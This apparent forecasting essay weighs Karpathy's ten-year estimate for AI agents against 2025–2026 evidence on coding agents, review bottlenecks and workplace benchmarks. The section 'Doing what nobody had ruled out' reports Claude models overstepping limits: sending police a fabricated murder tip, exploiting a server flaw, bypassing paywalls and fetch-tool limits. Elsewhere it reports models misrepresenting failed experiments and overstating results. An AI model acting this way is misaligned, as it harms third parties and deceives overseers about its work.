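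Relying on human help makes Waymo's cars less autonomous than they look, but it also weakens the case for a long wait for agents. The company needed a car that usually recognised when it was stuck and could stop safely until help came, not one that could handle everything alone. Agents could use the same arrangement more easily, because a half-finished spreadsheet, unlike a car in traffic, can wait overnight for an answer. How much this saves depends on how often agents need help. If one person can look after fifty agents, the customer saves most of the labour, but if each agent needs help every few minutes, the customer still has to employ someone to supervise them closely.

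Karpathy's best reply to the claim that agents face fewer obstacles than self-driving cars is that agents must handle a much wider range of tasks. That range may also explain why he and Mowshowitz disagree so sharply. Mowshowitz says a decade for working agents "seems like an eternity", unless Karpathy's idea of an agent is close to full AGI. An agent that has to do whatever an employer might give an intern does come close to that, and it will meet many more kinds of rare situation than a car. But a company can sell an agent for only one kind of work, just as Waymo keeps its cars to areas it has prepared. The range of tasks is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for Karpathy's intern, but not for an agent that only processes invoices.

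## How agents have done since October 2025

### Karpathy changes his mind about coding agents

In November 2025, a month after saying that agents "just don't work", Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code himself and left the rest to agents. By December, agents were writing about 80%. In a January 2026 post on X, he called this the biggest change to his coding in about two decades, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He thought agents, especially Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

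In the same post, Karpathy advised anyone working on code that matters to watch agents "like a hawk". Simple syntax errors had given way to the conceptual mistakes of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. They also sometimes changed or removed unrelated code that they didn't understand, according to *LLM Coding Notes*, a third-party summary of the post. Karpathy still called the change a huge improvement. He said it led him to take on projects he wouldn't have bothered with before, more than it sped up his work.

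In late February he went further, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though with "a number of asterisks". The main one seems to be that agents still need people for "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas" (quoted in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). His example of the change was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend.

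In March Karpathy gave an agent the training code for a small language model and left it alone for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when he applied them to a larger model. Five months earlier, he had found agents no net help in writing nanochat, a similar kind of program. But the March agent was adjusting existing code and could test every change against a score, whereas nanochat was a new program whose design was mostly in his head.

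On 19 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic, so his later remarks about Claude are those of an employee. He would work on pretraining, the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, and help start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). By early July he had written of Claude Tag, a new Anthropic product, that Claude "basically joins the team in a seamless way" (quoted in Haranas, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, 2026). That remark bears directly on the October standard, but he made it conditional on someone first doing the engineering on tools, memory, security and so on, which is the kind of work that took up most of his time on MenuGen.

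Karpathy was more cautious in a talk that spring. Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) summarises his point that models improve fastest where a computer can check their output. A model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code may still suggest walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be brought there. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* also quotes him as saying he felt he was "becoming a bottleneck", because he still had to know what was worth building and how to direct his agents.

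Karpathy doesn't appear to have withdrawn the "decade of agents" since October 2025, or to have repeated it.

### How much code agents write, and how much gets finished

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). Anthropic put the figure for September above 90% in an October securities filing, according to the news site Infobae. Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

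Those figures show that a company can rely on a coding agent every day. They are weaker evidence of a finished product, because Anthropic makes the agent, knows its faults better than any customer and profits when people believe it works. The agent's share of the code also doesn't show who decided what to build or who caught the mistakes. In a June talk reported by O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now do.

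In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured the same problem across hundreds of companies. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare changes at adopters with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have changed similarly without the agents.

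Agents increased the amount of code, but the August version of the paper found no statistically significant rise in finished work. In October, the news site Ars Technica covered the study and said a human review bottleneck had "absorbed" the gains, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The economists updated the paper on 14 November with five more months of data. The new results, described in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), are less bleak.

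| After a firm adopts agents | August version: 718 firms, data to March 2026 | November version: 655 firms, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (completed pieces of work) | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In the newer figures, finished work rose a little under a third as much as code did. The effects may have grown because the later data cover more months of the better models that Karpathy noticed in December, though the set of firms also changed. Both versions average over all the months since each firm adopted agents, so they probably understate the effect of the current models.

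Changes now take 56.1% longer to get approved. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Reported bugs did not rise significantly, which suggests that reviewers are catching most of the extra mistakes. Companies can't easily fix the delay by hiring, because people who already know the code do 82.8% of reviews. In the paper's five-year simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

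Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even steeper drop in gains between coding activity and releases. AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

None of this shows that agents write bad code, since a firm that insisted on reading every line could get the same result from excellent code. But companies that pay for agents have mostly not felt able to accept their work unread, and Karpathy had that sort of reliability in mind when he compared production software with driving.

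### Agents held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It scores them against the same requirements it would apply to an employee, and 100% would mean that it could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

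In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A busy manager could easily miss that mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

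A score of 65% with no acceptable tasks is works.all() at a small scale, since one missed requirement can make the whole piece of work unacceptable. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 93% per requirement, it would meet all ten about half the time. Agents could therefore improve for years without completing a task and then take over many tasks in quick succession. Epoch has already seen one task begin to be taken over. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

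Agents have improved faster at freelance work, though from a very low start. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the original professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder put the figure at 16.1% about eight months after the launch.

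That is still far short of one nine, or 90%. But the odds of success rose about sevenfold in those eight months, and at that rate agents would reach 90% roughly 15 months later. This extrapolates from only two points, and some of the gain came from better software around the models. Still, it shows that the wait could be either short or long even though today's score is low.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which is one version of the intern standard. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set the intern goal and judged the result itself, so Epoch's test is better evidence of how well agents meet someone else's standard.

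### Doing what nobody had ruled out

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. On a page with a police tip form, it claimed to recall someone near the scene "matching the description", although the page had no description. The police treated the message as spam and didn't pass it on to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

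The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude models also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. AI Forecast Ledger also mentions 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department site.

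Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. The report gives no failure rate, so we can't use these cases to work out how many nines of reliability the agent has reached. Haiku 4.5 is also a small, older model. But the police tip is a good example of why products are harder than demos. Anthropic's staff had written a sensible list of forbidden actions, and the agent met a case on the open web that the list didn't cover. Anthropic has since cut off all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

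### Inventing a training method

Part of Karpathy's case for long timelines was that agents were poor at writing novel code, and so wouldn't speed up AI research much. In October, Epoch tested something close to this by asking models to find a new training technique as good as one researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The researchers' technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

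*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was the best attempt by a model that had not already come across the method. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better, but they had already come across the method, so their results are not comparable.

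The test covers only one invention, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a published advance on demand. Still, it helps explain why the 20 improvements Karpathy's agent found in two days don't disprove his October complaint. Agents are much better at searching for small gains against a fixed score than at thinking of a new method.

### Has the forecast failed?

Karpathy's own words support a strong case against his ten-year forecast. His view of agents in software, the field he knew best, went from "just don't work" to "basically work" in four months. Software was also his main example of work that needs the reliability of a self-driving car. On this argument, if an expert can be that wrong about his own field, his ten-year estimate for other work deserves little weight.

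Anyone who reads the evidence this way has to explain why companies still review nearly everything and why no model passes Epoch's test, and also has to consider what Karpathy was forecasting. In October, when he was already using coding agents every day, he told Patel that his standard was an employee or intern. In February he was talking about coding agents that a person directs. The two statements therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, although he did misjudge how soon he would hand over most of his own coding.

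Defenders of the forecast can reply that the past year looks like the partial autonomy Karpathy recommended in June 2025. A programmer who checks everything will switch to agents as soon as correcting their code takes less effort than writing it by hand. That switch can be sudden even if the agents' reliability is rising slowly, and agents that write 80% of a programmer's code don't necessarily succeed at 80% of their tasks.

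Their difficulty is the speed, because Karpathy expected the industry to take about a decade to move the autonomy slider from one end to the other, but he moved most of his own coding a long way along it within weeks. Partial autonomy is also so broad that it could fit almost any outcome. If one person approved the work of a thousand agents, the work would still be partly autonomous, but the labour market would look very different.

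The intern half of Karpathy's standard complicates both sides' arguments, because employers check an intern's work, and an agent that makes the mistakes of a hasty junior developer sounds a lot like an intern. In coding, agents may have met that half in December 2025, apart from the ability to learn on the job. They haven't met the employee half, in coding or in most other office work. Tracking how much agent work companies accept without reading it would be a good way to measure progress towards the employee half. Epoch's chart-making task is a small example of such work, and the Jellyfish data suggest that it was still uncommon in August 2026.

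### How the forecast compares with others

Over the past 18 months, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. If Karpathy has too, his decade is too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups, including the author's own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who predicted the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

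Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd found that you would have done well to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. On this record, Karpathy's factor of five to ten looks too large. But the scoring doesn't cover his forecast, and a factor that worked over 18 months may not work over ten years.

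The predictions that went wrong were also mostly about benchmarks, which are closer to demos than to products. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. That fits a wide demo-to-product gap, but revenue fits it less well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Customers are evidently buying a lot of AI that they still have to supervise.

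People who follow the field closely still disagree about the next few years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both are predicting something much harder than an agent that could work as an intern, so Karpathy's 2035 would be much too late if Kokotajlo is right, and could be too late even if Erdil is right.

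Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to create a self-sustaining feedback loop without a large increase in computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will automate the whole research process in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as slow learning from experience to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in such a loop. Karpathy agreed with Erdil on this in October 2025, and since May 2026 his job has been to help use Claude to speed up AI research.
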